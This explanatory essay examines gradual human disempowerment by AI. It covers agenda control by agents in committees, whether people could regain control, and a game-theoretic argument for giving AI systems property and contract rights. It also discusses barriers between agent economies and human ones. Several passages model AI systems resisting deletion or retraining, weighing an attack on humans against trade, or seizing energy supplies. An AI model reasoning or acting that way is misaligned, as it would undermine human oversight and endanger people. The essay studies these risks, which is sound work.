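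Counting seats can also understate the agents' power. The four agents in the third committee cannot win a vote alone, but if they all run on the same model and tend to vote alike, they need only one human to join them, whereas the humans can win without them only if all five agree. An auditor would therefore have to check how independent the agents are of one another as well as how many seats they have.

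Agenda control is harder to detect because every voter can remain human. Suppose three people have to choose between suppliers A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A and the third C, A, B. Two people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. An agent schedules two votes, the first between two suppliers and the second between the winner and the third supplier. If the agent starts with A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B and C, B wins and then loses to A. The supplier that the agent holds back until the second vote always wins, so the agent can choose the result without voting or hiding any option. An agent that can also leave options out has even more control. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview about the model, Boudreaux calls this kind of influence "practically invisible".

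### The point past which people could not regain control

In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Moon and Boudreaux treat this as the point of irreversibility and want governments and organisations to monitor how close they are to it. This makes some sense, because a coalition that decides everything also decides whether to change the voting rules, so nobody outside it can vote their way back in.

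Read literally, however, the definition also fits some arrangements that protect people. If a committee requires unanimity, the only decisive coalition is the whole committee, so every human on it has a veto. The end state is therefore alarming only if the coalition contains few humans or none, and the second measure (size) is not enough to show that without the third (composition).

People have overthrown governments that held all the formal power, so the mathematics alone cannot prove that lost control would be permanent. In the interview, Boudreaux gives three practical reasons why people might fail to regain control from AI systems: the systems would have to choose to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from the many decision-making structures that relied on it would be complex and very expensive.

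A separate economic model described by MIT gives some theoretical support for the loss of skills. In the model, people who can get accurate answers from agentic AI put less effort into learning for themselves. Their learning also added to a stock of shared knowledge, so that stock starts to shrink. Moderately accurate AI can leave people better off overall, but very accurate AI does more harm than good. The process can have a tipping point because shared knowledge needs constant effort to maintain. The model concerns knowledge in general rather than the ability to run institutions.

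Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes areas such as democratic government, military decisions and critical infrastructure. They also want organisations to test whether they could restore human decision-making, which means keeping people who know how to do the work. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision an AI system handles. He and others are developing "agency audits" for new AI models.

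These quantities would be hard to measure outside a committee with written voting rules. The employee who approves 500 payments a day formally belongs to a decisive coalition, because no payment goes out without a click, but has little real influence over any of them. A low override rate is also ambiguous, since people accept both good recommendations and ones they have no time to check. The trend in the override rate would be more informative if the auditor occasionally planted a bad recommendation, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands in its test of software approvals.

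### Whether people would resist

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that gradual accounts of AI risk treat people too much as onlookers. He examines Kulveit and colleagues' paper and a 2025 scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh in which smaller harms from AI accumulate until society collapses. He writes that both describe feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that slows it down, such as protest, regulation or a change in public attitudes.

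People act on how they interpret a technology, so a widespread belief that AI threatens their jobs can produce a political movement before the jobs disappear. Jedlička compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause the failure. With AI, however, the expectation could prevent the predicted outcome, because people who expect to lose control may act to keep it. He calls the result a "social singularity", a break in social life caused by the expectation of a technological threshold. Such a break would be strong enough to redirect AI development before anyone reaches the threshold.

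People may also resist losing influence. According to reactance theory, people who feel that someone is taking away a freedom they value become motivated to restore it. Jedlička thinks a single worldwide slide into disempowerment seems unlikely, because the European Union's labour protections and social security could soften the effects of job losses, while China's government has tighter control over how companies deploy AI.

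Workers have often organised to resist new technology. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded limits on AI during their 2023 strike. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than earlier groups.

Kulveit and colleagues could draw a good reply from these precedents, however. Jedlička notes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The screenwriters had leverage because studios depended on them for scripts, and AI would reduce that dependence. Resistance is therefore most likely to succeed early, while firms and governments still need people, but the reasons to resist may become obvious only later. Kulveit and colleagues also expect states to have AI-enhanced security forces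 that could contain a revolt, though Jedlička thinks they examine this assumption too little.

Some of Jedlička's mechanisms could also speed up the loss of influence. He expects people whose income depends on AI companies to form a bloc that defends those companies, and people who grow attached to AI companions may campaign on the systems' behalf. Early decisions can become very hard to reverse, as the choice of railway track width did. A failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades. Jedlička accepts all this and acknowledges that events might follow the gradual account for a long time before any upheaval. His criticism weakens the prediction of a smooth decline more than it weakens the underlying argument about dependence.

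*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports an experiment that provides limited evidence about people's resistance to AI influence. Participants judged whether each partner was a human or an AI and rated, from 1 to 5, how willing they were to adopt the partner's way of expressing something. They were less willing when they believed the partner was an AI, with an estimated effect of −0.463 (95% confidence interval −0.671 to −0.254). But they were more willing to adopt expressions close to the group's norm, which worked against their reluctance to follow an AI. If agents can shift what a group regards as normal, people may follow them while still disliking AI. The experiment tested only agreement on expressions, with no money or political power at stake.

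### Agents that serve their owners

Some alignment researchers doubt that people would lose influence against their will if AI agents reliably did what their principals wanted and cost no more than agents that did not. Such an agent could give its principal honest, expert advice on how to keep a say in the economy. It could also earn the same returns on that person's savings as any other agent, read every proposed law and warn of any plan to sideline voters.

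The wealth example depends on the assumption that the agents are not aligned with humans. If every agent acted for a human principal who owned its assets, the 88% of wealth that the agents held after a century would belong to people, and humans as a whole would lose nothing.

Most individual humans could still lose influence. An aligned agent protects its own principal's influence, so people who start with large investments would have far more working for them than people who live on wages. If a small group owned the fast-growing assets, everyone else would end up with the 12%. Supporters of the alignment argument can accept this, and some of them worry more about people using AI to seize power than about gradual drift. But the question then becomes who owns the agents, and better alignment alone would not settle that. Alignment with a principal also offers no protection against a self-custodied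 agent that has no principal.

Faithful agents can also carry out choices that together harm everyone. Each dairy owner may want an agent that cuts labour costs, even if all of them would prefer an economy in which customers still had wages. To avoid this, the agents would need a way to negotiate and enforce a joint commitment, and their owners would have to want one. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger thezvi considers the problem serious even if the world survives the other dangers of AI, and knows of no good solution.

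Another reply is that AI systems can reshape what people intend. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) argues that an agent can therefore comply with every request while its user becomes less able to form independent intentions. The paper proposes giving AI systems a separate goal of preserving people's long-term agency. An agent with that goal might sometimes refuse to take over a decision its user wanted to delegate, and many users would probably switch to one that agreed. In the RAND interview, Boudreaux says he writes down his own ideas before consulting a model because he worries that he will tend to accept whatever it offers.

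### Whether voters would act in time

People can vote without owning anything or being useful to an employer. In a democracy, they could therefore tax agents, limit what agents may own or require that humans make certain decisions, even if humans held only 12% of the wealth.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is some evidence that democracies respond when automated decisions go wrong. According to Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, an automated system for monitoring welfare benefits led to false fraud accusations against more than 20,000 families and contributed to the government's resignation in 2021. But the response came only after the families had suffered. The families also knew they had been accused and could show the accusations were false, which gave journalists and members of parliament something specific to investigate.

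Relative disempowerment might never produce such a case. In the wealth example, people get 3% richer every year, so voters are richer at each election than at the last. After 25 years their share of wealth has fallen only from 99% to 95%. If voters waited until it reached 79%, they would still have about 20 years before the agents overtook them, enough time to pass laws if votes still counted. But by then agents or their owners could be funding campaigns, drafting bills, and using agenda control to keep the most effective remedies off the ballot.

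Many people also have no effective vote. *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* reports that about 28% of the world's population (2.3 billion of 8.2 billion people) lived in democracies in 2024, down from 52% (3.9 billion of 7.5 billion) in 2016. In 2024, 45 countries were becoming more autocratic and 19 more democratic. Relying on voters would therefore leave out most of the world's population, and even a democracy that limited its own agents would have to trade with countries that had not. These figures are not evidence that AI caused the decline in democracy.

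## Contract and property rights as a reason for peace

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, argue that the law should let advanced AI systems make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as companies already can. An agent that earned more by trading with people than by fighting them would then have a selfish reason to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein argue that these rights could prevent a violent conflict in which people or AI systems permanently disempower or destroy the other side, which they consider worse than people losing influence through trade.

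Their proposal applies to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that work autonomously and outperform humans at most economically valuable tasks. It uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The payoffs are illustrative, not measured, so the argument can show which conditions favour peace but not how likely those conditions are.

### A game without rights

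The model covers AI systems that have goals at least partly in conflict with human goals, can predict how people will react and plan around it, and are moderately powerful, meaning they could either defeat humans or lose to them. They don't have to be conscious or hostile. A system whose only goal was to find prime numbers would qualify, because it would need computers that people would rather use for something else. People can switch off weaker systems, and far stronger ones could win with almost no losses, so Salib and Goldstein expect rights to make little difference in either case.

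The law treats an AI system as its owner's property, so the owner may delete or retrain it. A company whose system shares 40% of the company's goals would gain by replacing it with one that shares 80%. The system can't achieve its goals if it is deleted, so it has reason to resist. Since police and courts would side with the owner, it also has reason to see them as opponents. Everyone shares the risk that the system retaliates, even though the benefit of shutting it down goes to the company.

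Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, humans and AI, who each choose once, at the same time, whether to attack the other side or ignore it (leave it alone). Attacking means trying to disempower the other side permanently, which for humans includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. Each cell lists the AI's payoff first, then the humans'.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
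|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans ignore the AI, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. If humans attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same is true for humans. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if both ignored the other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual attack is its only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which neither side could do better by changing only its own choice.

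The payoffs reflect four assumptions: the winner gains resources the loser would have used, fighting destroys some resources, attacking is better than being attacked, and two attacks destroy more than one. These assumptions are plausible, but they don't guarantee a prisoner's dilemma. If a surprise attack yielded only 2,500, peace would also be an equilibrium, because neither side would want to break it. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit, and they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

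*From Conflict to Coexistence*, a draft essay that builds on their model, changes the payoffs to represent an economy where people and AI already depend on each other. In its moderate case, the AI manages supply chains and electricity grids while people still run the power plants and data centres. Peace is worth 3,500 to each side, but the AI would get 4,000 from a surprise attack, so it attacks, and humans attack too because they foresee this. In its deep case, the AI relies on human labour to maintain and expand its data centres. Peace is then worth 4,000 to each side, while a surprise attack is worth 3,000 to the AI and 2,000 to humans, so peace becomes an equilibrium, though mutual attack is still one too. The payoffs are invented, as they were in the original model, but they show that some economic dependence may not be enough for peace, and that deep dependence might be enough without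 any new rights.

### Why a right not to be harmed is not enough

Threatening to punish an AI for bad behaviour would have little effect in this game, because it already expects humans to shut it down. The obvious alternative is to protect it, for instance with a right not to be deleted or given new goals. Its owner could still make it work almost entirely for human purposes, which Salib and Goldstein call exploitation. Their payoffs under such a right are:

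| | Humans exploit | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI obeys** | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The right moves 1,500 from humans to the AI when humans exploit it and it obeys. The AI now obeys because its payoff is 1,500, compared with 1,000 for attacking. Humans still prefer exploiting it (3,500) to leaving it alone (3,000). The result is peaceful but odd, because if humans became kinder and left the AI alone, it would do better by attacking.

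This solution also depends on the size of the payoffs. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploitation, so the total to be shared must exceed 4,000. If an unopposed attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer could satisfy both, although the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma.

The AI also might not believe the promise. Humans give something up each time they improve its protection, so they always have a reason to withdraw it. That reason gets stronger if they expect the AI to become more powerful, because attacking while they can still win may be safer than waiting. An AI that foresees this will attack first, so granting it the right will not prevent conflict.

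### How repeated trade changes the game

Salib and Goldstein use a sale to show how a contract can make both sides better off. Honest trade would give each side 3, but either would get 5 by cheating an honest partner, who would get 0. Without a court, each side does best by cheating, whether the buyer takes the goods without paying or the seller takes the money without delivering. Both expect to be cheated, so they don't trade and get 1 each. If a court can make a cheat pay damages and costs, the cheat gets only 2, so both sides prefer to keep the bargain.

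People and AI could not use a contract to promise not to attack each other, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. They could make ordinary bargains instead. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use for its own goals. Under current law, however, the AI's owner could confiscate the computing time or forbid the deal.

One such bargain is worth only 3 to each side, compared with the 5,000 from a surprise attack. But the two sides can keep trading as long as neither attacks, since an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, so in the model a long enough trading relationship is worth more than an attack.

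Peace is then an equilibrium, but mutual attack is still one too. A side that expects an attack does better by attacking, so each has to be confident that the other will choose trade. If R is the total that each side expects from trading, and p is the chance it gives to the other side choosing trade as well, then trade is the better choice when:

p × R > p × 5,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000

| Trades expected | Value of trade, R | Confidence needed, p |
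|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | over 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | over 50% |
| 3,000 | 9,000 | over 20% |

At 1,667 trades, then, even slight distrust could start a war. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains to grow far beyond this point, and they see law as a way to build trust in the meantime. People who gave rights to AI systems still too weak to demand them would be giving up profits they could have kept, and that would be better evidence of their intentions than a promise.

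The model also leaves out discounting, which means giving later gains less weight. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. That is true only if the discount is small. Suppose there is a 0.2% chance after each trade that the relationship ends for good. The expected value of all trade is then 3 ÷ 0.002 = 1,500, however long both sides hope to continue. Adding the 3,000 that each side got from peace in the original game brings the total to only 4,500, so a surprise attack would still yield more.

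Another simplification in the model makes peace look more attractive. A side that attacks after a thousand trades ends with a total of 5,000, as if its earlier earnings had vanished. In practice it would already have used much of what it earned, so it would compare the attack with the trade still to come. If both sides knew when trade would stop being worthwhile, an attack would look better once fewer than 1,667 trades remained, and each would have reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein accept that cooperation needs a game with no fixed last round.

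Research on human groups supports the idea that trade encourages peace. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade were more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. However, none of the groups involved could copy its own members or do without the other side's labour.

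### Property, lawsuits and duties

Contracts are of little use to an agent that can't keep what it earns, so Salib and Goldstein add a right to own property, including money. They also add a right to sue over deliberate or careless harm, since an offer from someone who is free to destroy you is closer to a threat. Their historical example is Portugal, where the Inquisition imprisoned wealthy merchants and took their assets. Foreign merchants became reluctant to deal with Portuguese traders, because a partner's arrest could wipe out what the partner owed them.

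They are more cautious about other rights. They make no firm prediction about votes for AI, noting that foreign companies can own property securely without voting. They think rights to self-improvement, reproduction and privacy would make people less safe, because an agent could improve or copy itself far faster than humans can learn or raise children, and privacy would let it hide how powerful it had become. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, a post that draws on their paper, goes further by suggesting that agents be given the autonomy they ask for, including self-ownership and many of the rights of adult humans, though it admits that this looks risky.

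Ownership also makes punishment possible, because an agent with money and future income has something to lose. Courts could fine it or ban it from certain kinds of business. In an earlier commentary, *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, Salib and Goldstein (2024) suggested prohibiting agents from buying weapons, redesigning their own minds or running influence campaigns. The 2026 article adds duties that would help regulators catch violations, such as keeping records of how an agent uses its computing power and handing over copies of its weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves).

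Ordinary damages would be too low for offences such as secret self-improvement, because the agent might not have hurt anyone yet. Salib and Goldstein would therefore base the penalty on how much the violation helped the agent towards uncontrollable power. But a court could not collect such a penalty from a self-custodied agent.

Writers also disagree about when such rights should begin. Salib and Goldstein would rather grant them too early than too late, possibly as soon as an AI can use them for its own benefit. They compare less capable systems to children, who can cancel their contracts in most US states. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, Assadi also argues for letting AI systems earn wages, own property and make contracts, but only once they have desires that persist across situations. He thinks it makes little sense to give property rights to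 current systems such as Claude 4.5 Opus.

### How people could trade with more capable agents

Trade can keep the peace only if people have something to sell. They could sell land or equipment, but Salib and Goldstein note that these sales would last only until the AI agents had bought what they wanted. After that, trade would depend on human labour still being worth something to the agents, even though they might do every job better.

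Economists' usual answer is comparative advantage. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less of other work to do it than another worker would. In an invented example, an agent and a person each have eight working hours a day. The agent's supply of chips limits its hours. Both need research reports and machine repairs, and the agent is better at producing each.

| | Reports per hour | Repairs per hour | Reports given up for one repair |
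|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | ½ |

Without trade, the agent spends two hours on the ten repairs it needs and writes 60 reports in the remaining six. The person splits the day equally, producing four reports and eight repairs. If they trade at one report per repair, the person spends all day making 16 repairs, keeps eight and trades eight to the agent. The agent makes only two repairs itself, which takes 24 minutes, and spends the rest of its day writing 76 reports, eight of which it gives to the person.

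| | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 60 reports, 10 repairs | 68 reports, 10 repairs |
| Person | 4 reports, 8 repairs | 8 reports, 8 repairs |

The person and the agent both end up with more reports and as many repairs as before. Any exchange rate between half a report and two reports per repair would benefit both, because the person gives up less than half as many reports to do a repair as the agent does. Drawing on the economist Noah Smith, Salib and Goldstein conclude that trade could continue however capable AI becomes, provided that human workers use little of the resource that limits the AI and that the AI has something much more valuable to do with it.

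They point to chips as a possible example. An AI can copy itself, so it isn't short of time in the way a person is, but each copy needs hardware to run on. People don't need advanced AI chips to live, so an agent could save chips by hiring people and paying them in things it can easily produce, such as vaccine formulas. Human work could even grow as a share of the economy if AI made everything else cheaper, just as agriculture and manufacturing shrank as shares of output in the twentieth century when they became more efficient.

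Comparative advantage does not guarantee good wages, though. If many people competed for a few repair jobs, the price of a repair would fall towards half a report, and at that price they would gain almost nothing from trading.

### What people cost in land and energy

People use land and energy that agents could also use. In the example, the agent gains eight reports a day from trading with the person, which it could write itself in 48 minutes of computing. If the land and energy that sustain the person could support more than 48 extra minutes of computing a day, the agent would gain more by taking them than by trading, assuming it could do so without losing much in a fight.

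More capable AI could make this better or worse for people. Salib and Goldstein argue that more powerful AI generally has more to gain from handing over minor tasks, because its time becomes more valuable. This holds if the agent improves mainly at its most valuable work. Suppose it learns to write 100 reports an hour but can still make only five repairs an hour. At the same price, it then gains 152 reports a day from the trade, and taking the person's land and energy would be worthwhile only if they could power about 91 minutes of computing a day.

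But if the agent becomes ten times better at both tasks, it still gains only eight reports a day from the trade, which it can now write in less than five minutes. The person would be as useful to it as before, but the land and energy would be worth ten times as much. An AI that could do nearly every job could probably also improve at many of them, so the less favourable case deserves at least as much weight.

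Salib and Goldstein accept that trade would stop protecting people if energy were the main limit on AI. An agent limited by energy would have reason to seize the world's power supply and let humans starve. They reply that a very capable AI might build fusion reactors, after which chips would be the limit again. That is possible, but an AI that can build reactors can probably build chip factories too. Each new chip needs electricity and space, so a growing population of agents could run into the energy limit repeatedly.

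### Agents strong enough to take

An agent might also stop trading because it became confident of winning a war. Salib and Goldstein argue that the agent would need to be extraordinarily powerful, since even a likely winner would lose whatever the fighting destroyed. In their example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each side could expect 40% of the original resources from fighting, so both should prefer any peaceful split that gives each side more than that.

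The same calculation shows that peace could last even as humans' share of resources shrank, leaving them relatively disempowered. Suppose the agents had a 95% chance of winning a war that would destroy only 5% of resources. If they fought, the agents could expect about 90% of the original resources and humans less than 5%. Peace would still be possible, but the agents would accept it only if humans kept less than about 10%.

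Salib and Goldstein suggest investing in defences that would deter AI from attacking. A switch that shut down dangerous AI only some of the time could still deter an attack. A system that crippled the production of advanced chips if AI tried to take over could also work, since people could manage without those chips more easily than AI could. However, a false alarm could destroy the trade the system was meant to protect, and whoever controlled it could threaten other people as well as AI. Salib and Goldstein present these ideas as sketches and say they are not military strategists.

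Salib and Goldstein also hope people can develop skills that complement those of AI, perhaps with brain-computer interfaces that agents would help to pay for. This would preserve the gains from trade, but people would have to retrain as fast as AI improved. They acknowledge that many American workers could not keep up with the much slower changes that followed the outsourcing of jobs to China in the early 2000s.

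### Wealth and political weight

The rights themselves might give agents the means to become so powerful that they no longer fear war or gain from trade. According to Salib and Goldstein, the rights would make people less safe only if an AI of moderate power used its earnings to reach that point. Humans might have won an early conflict with it, but they would lose a later one.

They still conclude that rights would be more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it. In their model, moderately powerful AI without rights almost certainly attacks, so the worst that rights can do is delay a war and make it more destructive. The argument depends on that assumption. If humans could keep such systems under control for decades without granting rights, or could agree not to build them, rights might create a danger that would not otherwise exist. The conditions under which rights do harm are also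 ordinary, since many successful firms use their profits to become more capable.

Duties not to buy weapons or political influence are meant to prevent this. Companies can't vote, but they hire lobbyists, fund research and decide where to create jobs, and a wealthy agent could do the same. Regulators would have to separate ordinary business from illegal influence, while agents would have the money and the motive to make the two hard to tell apart. If agents weakened the duties, they would keep the rights without the limits meant to make them safe.

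Salib and Goldstein recognise that rights might be hard to withdraw once agents become part of everyday life. They expect people to unite against AI if it did something frightening, such as trying and failing to take over. That answer works for the violent conflict they have in mind, but less well for a slow loss of human influence.

### Who would build an agent that keeps its earnings

A developer spends money on training an AI because it expects to own what the AI produces. Salib and Goldstein assume this in their first game, where companies want all the value their systems can create. They also concede that companies are unlikely to give bank accounts to older, less aligned systems unless the law requires it.

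Salib and Goldstein want legislation mainly because a single company would give up income by freeing its agents, while the benefit of a safer world would go to everyone, including its competitors. A law could make all the companies in a country accept the same cost. But it would not bind companies elsewhere, and those it covered could avoid it by no longer building agents that qualified for rights or by claiming that their systems had no goals of their own. Salib and Goldstein suggest that voluntary bargains might get more useful work than coercion would, even from weak systems. If so, companies would have a commercial reason to pay their agents, but there is no practical evidence for this yet.

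A law could let developers recover their costs from an agent's income, but this would weaken the agent's reason to keep the peace. In the model, the agent earns three units from each trade. If the developer took two of them, the agent would need more than 5,000 trades, rather than 1,667, before trading was worth more than an attack. A developer with a large enough claim on the agent's income would be in much the same position as an owner.

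The model also treats humanity as one player, so it doesn't show which people would gain. Data centre owners might earn a great deal from trading with agents, while other people might have little to sell. People with little to sell would still benefit from peace, but they would depend on others to share the proceeds of trade.

### When peace pays

The argument can be put as a condition that has to hold for both sides at once:

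what a side keeps in peace + its expected gains from future trade > its chance of winning a war × what the war would leave

Contract and property rights can make the gains from trade larger and more dependable, but they do not hold constant the agents' chance of winning a war or the amount it would destroy of what they want. As agents become stronger, they become more likely to win, and a war may destroy less of what they want. The gains from trade can shrink at the same time if human work becomes less useful to them. People who foresee this have a reason to attack early, while they can still win. Salib and Goldstein say that gains from trade avoid this trap, but this works only while both sides expect the gains to last. The First World War, which their article gives as a possible example of a war fought to stop a rising power, broke out between countries that traded heavily with one another.

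## Barriers between the agent economy and the human economy

Trade gives people and agents a reason to keep the peace, but it also lets trouble in one economy spread to the other. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) suggest controlling what passes between the two. They use "sandbox economy" to mean a set of linked digital markets where AI agents deal with one another. They classify such economies by origin (designed or unplanned) and by how permeable their border with the human economy is.

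| | Little crosses the border | Much crosses the border |
|---|---|---|
| **Designed** | A test market where agents trade with play money | A regulated market where agents buy computing time for households |
| **Unplanned** | Agents trading in tokens that few people accept | Agents using the same shops, banks and exchanges as people |

Tomašev and colleagues think current developments lead to the bottom-right cell, where agents join the existing economy. A single economy can also be partly designed and partly unplanned. For example, Zhang and Shang built worlds in which unplanned loans arose.

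A completely sealed agent economy would be useless to people, because nothing the agents produced could reach them. People therefore have to decide what may cross the barrier, how fast and on what conditions.

### How a border could contain a crash

Trading programs already react faster than people can. Researchers attribute the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse, to interactions among automated traders. Tomašev and colleagues cite this crash and warn that a similar one among AI agents could spread to the human economy.

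Suppose agents trade in their own currency, credits, which sell for $1 each. A faulty forecast makes thousands of agents sell at once, and within minutes a credit is worth 20 cents. How much the crash affects people depends on four kinds of connection between the agent economy and the human economy.

- **Currency conversion:** If anyone can exchange credits for dollars without limit, the exchange may run out of cash. If 10 million credits exist and the rules allow 2% to leave each day, at most 200,000 can leave on the first day.
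- **Credit:** A bank that lent $600,000 against credits worth $1 million now holds collateral worth $200,000. If the borrower defaults, the bank loses $400,000 and may lend less to customers who have never dealt with an agent. A ban on using credits as collateral would prevent this.
- **Physical goods:** Agents that own grain or buildings may sell them to raise money, which lowers prices for farmers and landlords. If human principals hold the title, the agents cannot sell without them, although a principal who needs cash might sell anyway.
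- **Speed:** If trades clear once an hour instead of continuously, people have time to find the faulty forecast before most of the selling happens.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest a separate agent currency, partly to insulate the two economies from each other, with some human oversight of exchanges into ordinary money. In a follow-up paper, *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues add circuit breakers, which are automatic rules that slow or halt trading. For example, a sudden surge in transactions between agents might first trigger higher fees for the fastest traders. If that failed, the system could pause all non-essential activity. They also consider a tiny tax on each interaction to discourage agents from flooding the market with offers, but warn that it has downsides.

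These controls stop financial losses better than they stop disruption. If cafés buy all their milk through agents, a pause in trading stops the deliveries even if no bank loses money. A limit on conversion can also start a rush, because holders who expect it to tighten will try to convert before it does. The case for these barriers rests mainly on analogy with financial markets, since nobody has tested them on a large economy of AI agents.

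### An auction with equal budgets

A barrier between the two economies can also keep existing wealth from determining whose agents get scarce resources. Tomašev and colleagues cite early studies in which more capable AI assistants negotiated better deals for their users. People who can afford better agents might therefore get richer and buy still better ones. To counter this, Tomašev and colleagues adapt an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. They propose giving every person's agent the same amount of a special currency and auctioning the shared resources, such as computing power, data sets and priority in a queue.

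Dworkin judged the result by an "envy test". An allocation passes if nobody would swap what they bought, plus any currency they have left, for what somebody else has.

Suppose 100 people receive 100 credits each, 10,000 in total, to spend in an auction for computing time. If there are 1,000 identical hours, the price settles at 10 credits and everybody gets 10 hours. An equal ration would give the same result without an auction, as *Competitive Equilibria with Unequal Budgets* (2021) shows for any single divisible resource. The auction becomes useful when people want different things.

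Suppose instead that there are 600 daytime hours and 800 night hours. Sixty people run shops and need answers while customers are waiting, so one daytime hour is worth three night hours to them. The other 40 run long calculations and don't mind when they run. The organiser raises the price of whichever hours are oversubscribed and lowers the price of the others until everything sells, at 10 credits for a daytime hour and 5 for a night hour. The shopkeepers spend all their credits on daytime hours, which cost twice as much as night hours but are worth three times as much to them. The other 40 buy the cheaper night hours.

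| | Equal ration | Value | Auction | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of 60 shopkeepers | 6 day + 8 night hours | 26 | 10 day hours | 30 |
| Each of 40 night users | 6 day + 8 night hours | 14 | 20 night hours | 20 |

The values express each person's hours in terms of night hours. Both groups do better than under the ration, and neither envies the other. A shopkeeper would value a night user's bundle at only 20, and a night user would value a shopkeeper's at only 10. Economists call this outcome a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes, and *Fair Division Without Disparate Impact* (2019) notes that it is always envy-free.

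An allocation can be free of envy and still benefit people unequally. In an example from *Competitive Equilibria with Unequal Budgets*, two people with equal budgets split a resource in half, but one gets 99 times as much benefit as the other. Similarly, somebody who needs three times as much computing time because of a disability would still get the same 100 credits as everyone else. The paper proves that suitable budgets and prices can support any efficient allocation, so an organiser who makes the budgets equal has chosen one idea of fairness over others.

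### What happens when people can sell their credits

Suppose people can now sell credits for money. Ten wealthy people (six shopkeepers and four night users) want more computing time. Together they buy 80 credits from each of the other 90 people at $1 a credit. Each buyer pays $720 and ends up with 820 credits, while each seller receives $80 and keeps 20 credits. The prices of computing time stay at 10 and 5 because the buyers include the same mix of shopkeepers and night users as the whole group.

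| | With equal budgets | Buyer after the sale | Seller after the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper | 10 day hours | 82 day hours | 2 day hours |
| Night user | 20 night hours | 164 night hours | 4 night hours |

A tenth of the people now have 82% of the computing time. Every sale was voluntary, and a seller may have needed the $80 more than the hours, so a ban on sales would take away a choice some people value. But wealthier people's agents again get more of the resources, which the equal budgets were supposed to prevent. The inequality may also grow, because the sellers' agents have less computing time for the next negotiation.

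*CARMA* (Elokda, Cenedese and colleagues, 2022) models a version in which nobody can sell credits. Commuters bid credits for a fast lane, and the system redistributes the spent credits at the end of each day. In the model, access to the lane does not depend on income, and congestion falls almost as much as under an ideal toll. But people can get around a ration without buying credits. When Chinese cities restricted driving by licence plate, wealthier people bought additional cars. An agent's owner could likewise pay other people to run the agent's calculations on their credits, so a ban on selling credits would also have to cover the resale of computing time.

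People also have unequal resources outside the auction. Someone with a private data centre would get the same 100 credits as someone with no computer. *Targeting Without Transfers* (2026) describes this problem at Feeding America, a network of more than 200 US food banks that bid for donated food in an artificial currency. The network allots the currency by the population each bank serves, which does not fully account for how generous local donors are.

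Feeding America is nevertheless the best practical evidence for such auctions. According to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, the network introduced its system in 2005, and its annual food supply rose from 220 million pounds in 2006 to 340 million in 2011. A quarter of the food banks collected only half as many pounds as under the old system, because they saved their currency for the food they most needed. The network auctions food twice a day and redistributes the spent currency at midnight. Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025) reported that the auctions were still running two decades later. However, the food banks share a charitable purpose and trust the market's operator. Chicago Booth also warns that most artificial-currency markets break down quickly, and that bidders who doubt the market will last have a reason to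 spend everything at once.

Strangers also seem able to use these systems. In *Dynamic Resource Allocation with Karma*, Elokda, Bolognani and colleagues (2024) recruited 400 people online to bid for a resource over 50 rounds. Each person started with nine credits, and a random draw set how urgently they needed the resource in each round. About 90% scored better than they would have under random allocation, even though many bid too much when their need was low. Most of the others had stopped taking part.

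AI agents might do worse than people if they don't adjust their bids. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulated a town where 100 language-model agents earned wages, ran businesses and set prices. When the researchers increased tourist demand twelvefold, business revenue rose 4.62-fold, but wages hardly changed and the agents repriced only 0.3% of 3,981 menu items. An auctioneer who set prices would avoid part of this problem, but the agents would still have to react to them.

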